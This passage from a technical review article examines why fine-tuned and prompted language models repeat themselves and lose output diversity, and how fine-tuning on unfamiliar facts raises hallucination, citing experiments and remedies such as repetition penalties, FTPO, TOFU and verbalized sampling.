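The experiment is well controlled, but it leaves out most of what makes prompting useful. A prompt can't refer to an invented grammar by name, and the model learned nothing in pretraining about what the grammar's strings should look like. By contrast, a prompt can simply ask for disgust, because the model already learned that style in pretraining. The results of Ghosh and colleagues therefore apply best to patterns that one can show but not easily describe, such as a company's private notation or, perhaps, a novelist's syntax. They also measured recognition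 rather than writing, so a model with an AUC of 0.99 might still repeat itself when generating text.

### Does a larger model need less training?

The comparisons only partly support the idea that prompting catches up with fine-tuning as models get larger and generally better at following instructions. With only a prompt, gpt-4.1-mini reached the conversational target twice as often as the tiny Llama. But among the persona models, prompting worked best for the smallest, Gemma 3 4B. In the invented languages, larger models made better use of examples in some families but not in others. Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters ranked among the good few-shot learners, while Llama 3.1 with eight billion ranked among the poor ones. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining, including how often particular tokens appeared in the training data, matter more than size here.

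Model size seems to matter less after fine-tuning. An eight-billion-parameter Llama learned the conversational style about as quickly as the one-billion version, though its answers were slightly closer in meaning to the reference answers.

All these models are old by now. The newest one that any of the five studies both prompted and trained is gpt-4.1-mini, from April 2025. A current model may be able to play a persona from a list of ten statements without exaggerating it, which would remove much of the advantage that Maiya and colleagues found for training. Prompted models may improve more slowly at literary style. Trained writers preferred the human passage nearly three times out of four, even though GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were leading general-purpose models at the time and had 20 excerpts and an expert's description to work from.

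## Why do fine-tuned models repeat themselves, and do prompted ones?

Any language model can get stuck repeating itself, because a phrase already in the text becomes more likely to come up again. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce or increase this repetition, depending on the training examples. Fine-tuning led to loops in Sahler and Jentzsch's model, but models with no added training also loop on some prompts and overuse certain stock phrases.

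### How a loop starts and keeps going

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and begins its next sentence with "I love". Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how much more likely "oranges" is at this point than it was the first time (*Learning to Break the Loop*, 2022). They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model, and tracked the probability of every token. After one earlier copy, over 90% of tokens had become more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had already found this feedback loop in GPT-2, for phrases of any length (*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2019).

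Sentences made of random words showed the effect too, but the probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and higher. A model is therefore most likely to get stuck repeating sentences to which it initially assigned a high probability, and greedy decoding picks those sentences.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on induction heads, parts of a model that copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it. Some copying is necessary, for example to spell a character's name the same way throughout a story, but it becomes a problem when the model copies whole sentences.

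How long a loop lasts depends on how peaked the model's next-token probabilities are. If each token continues the loop with probability q, the loop lasts 1/(1 − q) tokens on average, including the token that breaks it. The average is 10 tokens when q is 0.90 and 100 when q is 0.99. In a real loop, q also tends to rise with each repetition, so a loop that starts at 0.90 can soon reach 0.99. If q stayed at 0.99, about 8% of loops would outlast a limit of 256 tokens, and at 0.999 about 77% would.

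Temperature changes q. If there is only one alternative token, a q of 0.90 means the odds of staying in the loop are 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 81 to 1, which gives an expected run of 82 tokens. A temperature of 2 takes their square root, 3 to 1, which gives an expected run of 4. Under greedy decoding, the model never leaves the loop as long as the looping token remains even slightly more probable than the alternative.

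### What fine-tuning can add

Repetitive training text has the clearest effect. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different instruction datasets and measured the share of word pairs in each text that repeat an earlier pair (1 minus Distinct-2).

| Training data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
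| No fine-tuning | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca plus examples made from Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Examples made from Wikipedia only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Fine-tuning on one dataset removed about two thirds of the base model's repetition, while fine-tuning on another increased it. The datasets also differ in subject and format, so repetition in the training data may not explain the whole difference. Two further experiments with GPT-2 give stronger evidence that repetitive training text causes repetitive output. Li and colleagues divided each of five text collections by how repetitive the texts were and trained a separate model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts repeated themselves more. When they instead hid repeated words from the model's attention during training, its output became much less repetitive, although the training texts hadn't changed. To check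 for this cause, a developer can cut the training answers to equal length, count their repeated pairs, and search them for the phrases the model keeps repeating.

Training on few examples, or many similar ones, should also make loops more likely, as should extra epochs, which make the probabilities more peaked, but there is less direct evidence for this. Sahler and Jentzsch attributed loops to a lack of variety but tested only one dataset. Lazaridis and colleagues saw the danger of overtraining when they tried to remove loops by training Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of preferred and rejected tokens. When they stopped early, the model no longer looped on any of 400 test prompts. After a full epoch, it looped on 23 or 26 of them, depending on the detector, and six of its seven benchmark scores had dropped sharply. This was preference training, so supervised fine-tuning may behave differently. Developers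 can test for overtraining by saving copies of the model during training, having each one write long answers, and checking whether the later copies loop more.

Another possible cause is a missing end marker. Each training answer should finish with the token that ends a reply, but a script that shortens long answers can cut it off. Some training code also uses the same token for padding and for the end of an answer. If that code labels all padding −100, the loss ignores the end marker too. In either case, the model never learns to stop, and once it has finished answering, the most likely continuation may be to repeat itself. This explanation follows from how the loss works, but controlled experiments on it are hard to find. The typical sign is a complete, sensible answer followed by repetition. Checking whether the last label of each training example is the end marker will confirm or rule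 out this cause.

A mismatch in chat format can look similar. If training and live use have different templates, the model receives unfamiliar markers and may not behave as it did in training. The software may also be set to stop at a different end marker from the one the model learned to write, so the model keeps generating after its answer is finished. Stray markers and invented user messages are typical signs. The surest test is to run one conversation through both the training code and the live software and compare the tokens.

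Small processing errors can affect measurements of looping. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, retrained several small models after a reader noticed that their code hadn't masked the padding. The correction changed some findings, including how strongly loops reinforced themselves in one setting, but not the main conclusions.

### Examples that are too hard to learn

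Severe loops have returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers often make small reasoning models by fine-tuning them on a larger model's working. Pipis and colleagues gave reasoning models competition maths problems and counted an answer as looping if one passage of about 30 words appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose working it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have looped just as rarely, so the student must have learned something wrongly.

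The same experiments compared these models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions, which is close to comparing prompting with additional fine-tuning. Phi-4 barely looped, while Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained further on reasoning, looped heavily. Some Qwen models showed the same pattern. Two of the four instruction-tuned models looped noticeably, though less than their reasoning counterparts. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which gives them more chances to start looping.

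Pipis and colleagues think one cause is steps that are too hard for the student to learn. Suppose that at some point in a problem the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and starts again with probability 0.3. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Starting again still has probability 0.3, so it is now the most likely choice, and a greedy student starts again every time. More generally, if the teacher restarts with probability p and the student can't distinguish between n steps, each step gets (1 − p)/n while restarting keeps p.

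They tested the idea with small models trained from scratch to find a path through a graph with five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. In a further test, when one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of restarting rose towards 1 the longer a loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Anyone training on a teacher's answers should therefore filter out those that loop, even if there are few of them.

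OpenThinker3 behaved similarly on a real problem about pairing letters into words. It kept restating how to form a word until it was repeating the same sentence endlessly. The researchers gave the text from just before this final loop to the teacher, which also used greedy decoding but did not get stuck. Since both models had the same preceding text, the difference must lie in their weights.

These loops are more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, also found that getting stuck in the reasoning triggers loops, and that models repeat an idea in different words before they repeat the text itself. If loops appear mainly on difficult questions, the training answers may be beyond the model's abilities, even if they are clean and varied.

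### Repetition with prompting alone

Lazaridis and colleagues studied loops in the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models by asking them for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and the other 41 were all "Volans". Rewording the request didn't fix the problem.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers were looking for prompts that cause loops. In a later test, 46 of 384 answers looped, all in response to reworded versions of the original prompts. None of the 128 answers listing US states or chemical elements looped. When given more room to write, the 31-billion-parameter model could use thousands of tokens revising the title of a single television episode. Part of the reason may be that the model doesn't know the title, which an instruction can't fix.

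Few-shot prompts can cause repetition in a different way. If all the examples open with the same phrase, the model will probably copy it, because the prompt already repeats it several times. This doesn't necessarily turn into a loop. With six examples in the prompt, Sahler and Jentzsch's model repeated word pairs about as rarely as it did with none. Varying the wording of the examples shows whether they are the source of a phrase.

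In a long chat, the model's own earlier replies work like additional examples. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and user reports. In one report, a user who had exchanged about 500 role-play messages with a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro complained of recycled dialogue and praise, but didn't publish the full conversation. Starting a new chat is a simple test, since a phrase that disappears probably came from the chat history.

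Phrases that a model keeps using in new chats probably come from its training. Wu and colleagues use "verbal tic" for expressions, such as routine praise or canned reassurance, that keep recurring with little connection to what the situation needs. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B with human text and found that the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's writing. That figure is so large partly because people hardly ever use the name. Some models used the contrast "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as human writers. Related models shared many of the same habits, which also suggests that training is the source.

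There is little comparable data on verbal tics in the newest models, and users disagree about them. One reviewer praised GPT-6 Astra's precise wording in fiction written with extra writing instructions, but found that it repeated explanations in a popular-science piece written without them. Because the tasks were different, the instructions may not be why the fiction was better.

Models that use software tools can also repeat actions. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version meant to repeat itself less. According to Wu and colleagues, the fault was identical tool calls within one response. The case shows that a hosted model's repetition rate can change without any change to the prompt, though it is not evidence about stock phrases. In its documentation for Kimi, Moonshot AI suggests treating a similar problem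 by prompting, with a reminder after three identical calls in a row and a stronger one after five and again after eight, provided the calls are making no progress.

### Which remedies treat the cause?

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, even when repeating it would be correct. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 (1.00 means none) reduced repetition in several cases and did no harm when a small Gemma model wrote Rust code. At 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the length limit with worsening syntax. Rust programs often need "writeln!" many times, and once the penalty had made it unlikely, the model wrote "writable!" instead. Its refusals also changed, from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The 31-billion-parameter model did not have these problems with the code, so a setting that is safe for one model may cause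 errors in another.

Nucleus sampling and higher temperatures give a model more chances to leave a loop, but don't correct what it has learned. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) makes the same objection to relying on decoding alone. In the version of the graph task that included wrong turns in training, raising the temperature to 1 greatly reduced looping, but the model still took 67 tokens on average where a perfect learner needed 25. When the model's errors were small, its answers at that temperature were about as short as the ideal. Raising the temperature is therefore a reasonable fix for a model that has nearly learned the task.

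Stock phrases need different treatment. A sampler called DRY reliably stops loops by blocking sequences that have already appeared in the text, but it doesn't stop the model from naming a character Elara in story after story. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that checks for listed phrases, goes back to the start of any that appear and chooses another word. It suppressed 8,000 patterns without lowering the quality of the writing, but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. Banning the first token of each phrase is faster but much cruder. Banning "catatonic" this way, if its first token is "cat", also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues write that telling the model to avoid certain words has limited effect and can even backfire.

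A length cap saves money and spares the reader, but it leaves the loop in place and also cuts off good long answers.

Cleaner data does treat the cause when the training answers are repetitive, as Li and colleagues' results suggest. Training can also target repetition directly. Xu and colleagues fed their model artificial texts in which one sentence repeats over and over, with this loss for each token:

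L = −log(1 − |p_n − λ × p_(n−1)|)

Here p_n is the token's probability in the nth repetition, and λ sets how fast it should fall. If λ is 0.5 and the probability was 0.8 in the previous repetition, the loss is lowest when the new probability is 0.4. Mixing training on this loss with ordinary training reduced repetition and improved the text. Because the penalty applies to repeated sentences, the model can still reuse names and set phrases.

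A newer method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), trains only on the token where an unwanted phrase or loop begins and barely changes the other probabilities. Paech and colleagues used it to remove 83% to 92% of listed phrases while keeping writing quality within 1% of the original. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that FTPO cut the rate of loops on hard maths and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of the company's models.

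Lazaridis and colleagues tried the same method on Qwen. It stopped all 181 loops that one detector had found, but 113 of those answers still reached the length limit without finishing. On a small Gemma model, with only 2,080 training pairs, it brought no net improvement. Their own approach, altering a few neurons or other small parts of each Gemma model, reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. Changing a single neuron in the smallest model eliminated all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose that neuron, but only reduced loops from 6 to 4 on new prompts.

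For models that learn from a stronger teacher, Pipis and colleagues propose adding short hints to the training answers wherever the student struggles. They haven't tested this, but they tested a related change on their graph task. When the teacher chose branches at random, the greedy student took its most frequent branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of attempts. After training on examples that favoured untried branches, it never took the same branch twice and always reached the goal.

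## Does fine-tuning make a model's answers more alike?

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually makes a model give fewer different answers to the same prompt. This is separate from loops within one response, because each answer can read well by itself even if ten of them tell the same story. How much variety is lost depends heavily on the training data. Using a chat template in the prompt can also narrow a model's answers, but asking for several answers at once can restore much of the variety.

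### Why one example answer counts against the others

Suppose that four openings for a story are equally good and a base model gives each a probability of 0.25. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

For four equal probabilities, H is 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of answers, here 4. Suppose training on one of the openings raises its probability to 0.85 and leaves the others at 0.05 each. The entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, or 1.8 effective answers. The model can still write all four openings, but 17 in 20 stories will start the same way.

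Meanwhile, the cross-entropy loss falls from −ln 0.25, or 1.39, to −ln 0.85, or 0.16. Further training would keep lowering the probability of the other three openings, just as it would for nonsense.

The loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the formula. If the data contained all four openings equally often, the pushes would cancel out at a probability of 0.25 each and the model would keep them all. But instruction datasets such as Alpaca generally give one answer per instruction. The effect also extends to other prompts, since a model that has learned to concentrate probability on one wording across thousands of examples will probably do the same elsewhere.

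### How much variety six models lost

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca and compared ten answers to each test prompt. The models wrote endings for 100 short stories in one test and responded to 129 short questions and requests in the other. The table shows the results for Mistral-12B. A higher Self-BLEU means more similar answers, and a model judge scored quality out of 5. The last three rows are for versions trained with alternative losses.

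| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Small prompts: Self-BLEU | Small prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the answers and made them much more alike. The other models followed the same pattern, except that Qwen-3-8B's Self-BLEU on stories fell slightly, from 24.9 to 22.3. Its attempts at step-by-step reasoning had already made its answers unusually similar before fine-tuning. On the small prompts, its score rose like the others', from 31.5 to 44.9.

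The before-and-after comparison probably overstates the harm. Some of the base models' variety came from poor answers that went wrong in different ways. On the story test, the fine-tuned models also received an instruction template, while the base models continued the text without one, so the change in Self-BLEU reflects both the fine-tuning and the template.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, isolated the effect of fine-tuning by changing only the weights. They asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers A in this example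 scores 0.3.

They then took the difference in weights between the OLMo 2 base model and its fine-tuned version and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The average distance was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 1.25 times as much. The prompt stayed the same, so a template can't explain the trend. More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on non-instruction text scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

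### Training losses that preserve more answers

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to two processes. First, the model learns little from rare patterns in the training data. If 95 of 100 example jokes are puns, it may learn to write puns and little else. Second, the model loses part of the range it acquired in pretraining, which they call forgetting. They tested loss functions designed to counter each process.

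GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) is meant to reduce forgetting. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that it has the same gradient as cross-entropy calculated at a lower temperature, β. With β at 0.8, the calculation replaces the story example's probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 with about 0.92 and 0.027. Cross-entropy would raise the example's score by 0.15 and lower each rival's by 0.05. GEM would raise the example's score by only 0.08 and lower each rival's by 0.027, so its updates shrink sooner and leave the alternatives more probability.

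Focal loss, borrowed from computer vision, is meant to help with rare patterns. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the token:

L = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability the model gives the example's token. With γ at 3, the push is 1.29 times the usual size when p is 0.1, but only 0.004 times when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on the examples the model still predicts badly. Tempered focal loss (TOFU), Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method, applies this weighting to GEM's gradient.

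TOFU gave more varied answers than cross-entropy, focal loss or GEM in both tests and for all six models, but scored 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on quality than cross-entropy. It nearly restored the base model's variety in Mistral's stories, though answers to small prompts stayed more alike than before training. The answers also varied more in meaning. On NoveltyBench, which counts answers with different meanings, Mistral averaged 6.6 different answers out of ten with cross-entropy, 8.0 with GEM and 8.2 with TOFU, so GEM alone gave most of the improvement.

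These results fit the two proposed causes but don't prove them. Focal loss also stops raising a token's probability once the token is likely, so it may preserve variety simply by keeping the model less certain. In theory, GEM trained to completion would give the same model as cross-entropy sampled at a temperature of 1/β, or 1.25 in the example. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real fine-tuning stops well before that point. But they sampled every model at temperature 1 in the writing tests, so the tests don't show how much of GEM's gain cross-entropy would have matched at a slightly higher temperature.

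The study compares training methods but doesn't test prompting, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would have produced the same behaviour with more variety.

### The training data matter as much as the method

The data's role is easier to see in Olmo 3, a family of open models, because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, across 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from only two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning the resulting model on broader data restored some of that variety, leaving it 38% below the base model's level.

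The answers lost more variety in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model produced the same few stories in different words, so a developer who measured only vocabulary would have seen an improvement.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of diversity comes from supervised fine-tuning and how much from the preference training that often follows. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that found that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity, while DPO, a preference-training method, lowers it. It also cites work that traced one model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

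Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, also attribute much of the loss of diversity to preference data. They found that human raters favour text that is more probable under a base model, even between answers rated equally correct, so training on those ratings favours the most conventional answer. But in their own test of poems by Tülu 3 70B, supervised fine-tuning roughly halved diversity before any preference training, from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8%. Preference training with DPO then roughly halved it again, to 10.8%. Other studies may have found smaller losses from supervised fine-tuning because of the breadth of the data used.

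Most models that people prompt have already been through both stages, so prompting only avoids whatever a further round of fine-tuning would remove.

### Prompts and formats that narrow the answers

Prompted models give similar answers, though the best-known evidence exaggerates how similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then converted the answers into vectors to compare them. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

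Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline for similarity, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request have a typical similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas clearly differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Neither study collected a usable set of human answers, and people may often choose a river too.

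The chat template accounts for some of the sameness. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the usual template and as bare text. Bare text produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance in meaning between story endings was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. Fine-tuning probably taught the models to answer in a certain way after such markers, so the template leads them to give the similar answers they learned in training.

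Dropping the template after training can make a model perform worse. A small Llama model fine-tuned with a template solved 39% of a set of school maths problems with the template and 24% without it. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Training and using the model without a template avoided both drops and gave more varied answers on most tasks, though the improvement on short stories was small. Only people who control the training can do this.

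Asking a model to be creative doesn't reliably make its answers more varied. When Yun and colleagues added such a request to the template, a small Llama model's news topics became much more varied, but its stories barely changed and its book recommendations became less varied. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with prompts that asked for unexpected imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and they didn't check whether quality suffered.

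Persona prompts don't necessarily make answers more varied either, and in one comparison fine-tuning did better. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which has a separately fine-tuned module for each of several demographic groups, on 193 survey questions. Depending on the group, persona prompts produced the same answer every time on 6 to 17 questions, and the fine-tuned modules did so on 0 to 7. The modules had fewer such questions in all ten groups. With no persona, there were 10 such questions. Fine-tuning on the differing views of many people could well preserve variety, for the same reason that training on all four story openings would.

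### Asking for several answers at once

A more dependable prompt asks for several answers in one response. In Zhang and colleagues' version, called verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for five responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample from the full range of possible responses or only from unlikely ones. On poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. In the Tülu poem test, diversity with verbalized sampling was still about 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for the direct prompt.

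Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model still gives its most typical response, but when the request is for a range of answers, the most typical response is a varied set of answers. A simpler mechanism probably helps too. Separate requests all begin from the same input, whereas in a list the earlier answers are already in the text when the model writes the next one.

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 with separate calls and 0.03 when the model gave the probabilities. It was also 0.03 when the model gave a plain list of sample answers.

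Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, but the probabilities may matter less than the list. When people rated how different the answers were, with 4 meaning very dissimilar, jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the correct ones with the plain request and 87% with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

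Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of prompt with fine-tuning in a test where the model plays someone whom another speaker is trying to persuade to give to charity. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched the human pattern of donations about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on real conversations, but its wording was more complex than the fine-tuned model's or the people's. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than the Llama model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

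Asking for a list of answers can lower quality, especially with smaller models or when the prompt asks for too many. Lists also don't suit a program that needs one independent answer per call, but varying the prompt can help there. Jang and colleagues simulated survey respondents and randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona. This cut the distance from real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had very little effect.

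### Why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy

Raising the temperature flattens probabilities that training has made too peaked. In the story example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the most likely answer from 0.85 to 0.58 and raises each of the others from 0.05 to 0.14. This increases the effective number of answers from 1.8 to 3.1.

But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the model's vocabulary includes another 1,000 words that make no sense at this point, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they account for 0.1% of choices at temperature 1, but 39% at temperature 2. Nucleus sampling can remove some of them, but it can also remove unusual words that would have worked.

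Some distributions are too peaked for any practical temperature to fix. In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the gap between the two highest scores exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. With a gap of 14, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17. The interface allowed at most 2, which would leave the odds at about 1,100 to one.

Yun and colleagues also found that raising the temperature increased variety much less with a template than with bare text. A moderate increase is still worth trying, and it works alongside other methods. In Zhang and colleagues' poem tests, combining temperature with verbalized sampling gave a better balance of quality and diversity than direct requests or plain lists over the same range of temperatures.

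### When similar answers are better

Similar answers help when only one answer is right. Ten customers who ask how long they have to return a purchase should all get the same answer, and a program that reads a model's output needs a consistent format.

Some of the variety that fine-tuning removes consists of wrong answers. On school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the finished reasoning model in 93%, although both almost always got at least one of 16 attempts right. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only, to separate the loss of wrong answers from a real narrowing of the correct ones. On simple programming tasks, real narrowing accounted for 38% of the lost variety, and having fewer wrong answers accounted for the rest. On a test of following precise instructions, real narrowing accounted for 83%.

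Whether variety helps can also depend on how many answers someone can check. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave it 16 attempts at each school maths problem. The model trained with cross-entropy got 60.1% of attempts right and solved 81.7% of the problems at least once. The model trained with TOFU got only 46.8% of attempts right but solved 88.0% of the problems at least once. They had to sample the TOFU model at a temperature of 0.3 because its results were too unstable at 1. The cross-entropy model is therefore better for a user who sees a single answer, and the TOFU model is better for a system that can test all 16 and keep a correct one.

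## What happens when new facts are put into a prompt or trained into the weights?

A model can use a new fact as soon as it is in the prompt, and it can usually draw simple conclusions from it. Training the same fact into the weights is slower, and the model often can't use the fact in a different form from the one it saw in training. Learning new facts this way also makes the model more likely to answer other questions wrongly. But a model may also follow facts in a prompt when they are wrong, or drop them when a user objects.

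### Why an unknown answer makes a risky example

Suppose a training example asks where a place called Benedict is, and the answer is Hubbard County. If the model already has this fact, training mostly teaches it to state the fact when asked. If it doesn't, Hubbard County is one of thousands of plausible answers, and training still pushes the model to give it confidently. After many such examples, the model may learn to name a place whenever a question asks for one, whether or not it has the fact.

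Several researchers had suggested this, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for each prompt.

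| Category | How the model answered before training | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were in none of them. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had memorised all the training examples. When half the examples in the dataset were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

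A straight line describes the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the examples are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the line gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once the model has learned the unknown half too, the line gives 36.4%. Both figures are about two points lower than the measured values, but the drop of 4.2 points matches the measured drop.

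The damage was much greater when every training example was unknown. On questions from the highly known group, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. A company does something similar when it fine-tunes a model for many epochs on only its own internal facts.

Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all of this harm. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. But early stopping works because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it only suits developers who want to teach a style or format and don't need the model to learn those facts.

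Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers that the model didn't already know with "I don't know". Out of 100 test questions, the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong at its best point in training. The relabelled model got fewer right, about 36, but only 22 wrong, and it declined the other 41. Longer training lowered the ordinary model's accuracy, but not the accuracy of the answers the relabelled model gave.

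Training a model only on facts it already knows can also weaken its knowledge of other facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two models on maybe-known facts alone. Afterwards, 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had known well had dropped to weakly known or unknown, compared with 1% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes are noise, since a fact can change category when researchers test the same model again.

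### Does the model learn to guess, or overwrite what it knew?

Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For instance, learning unknown locations could lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers. But storing new facts could also cause these errors by damaging old ones.

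There is good evidence of such damage in very small models. For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people, a method called replay, helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial fall.

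In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the harm came late in training. Both results can be right because the models differ greatly in size and earlier training, so a developer can't assume that the first few hundred steps are safe.

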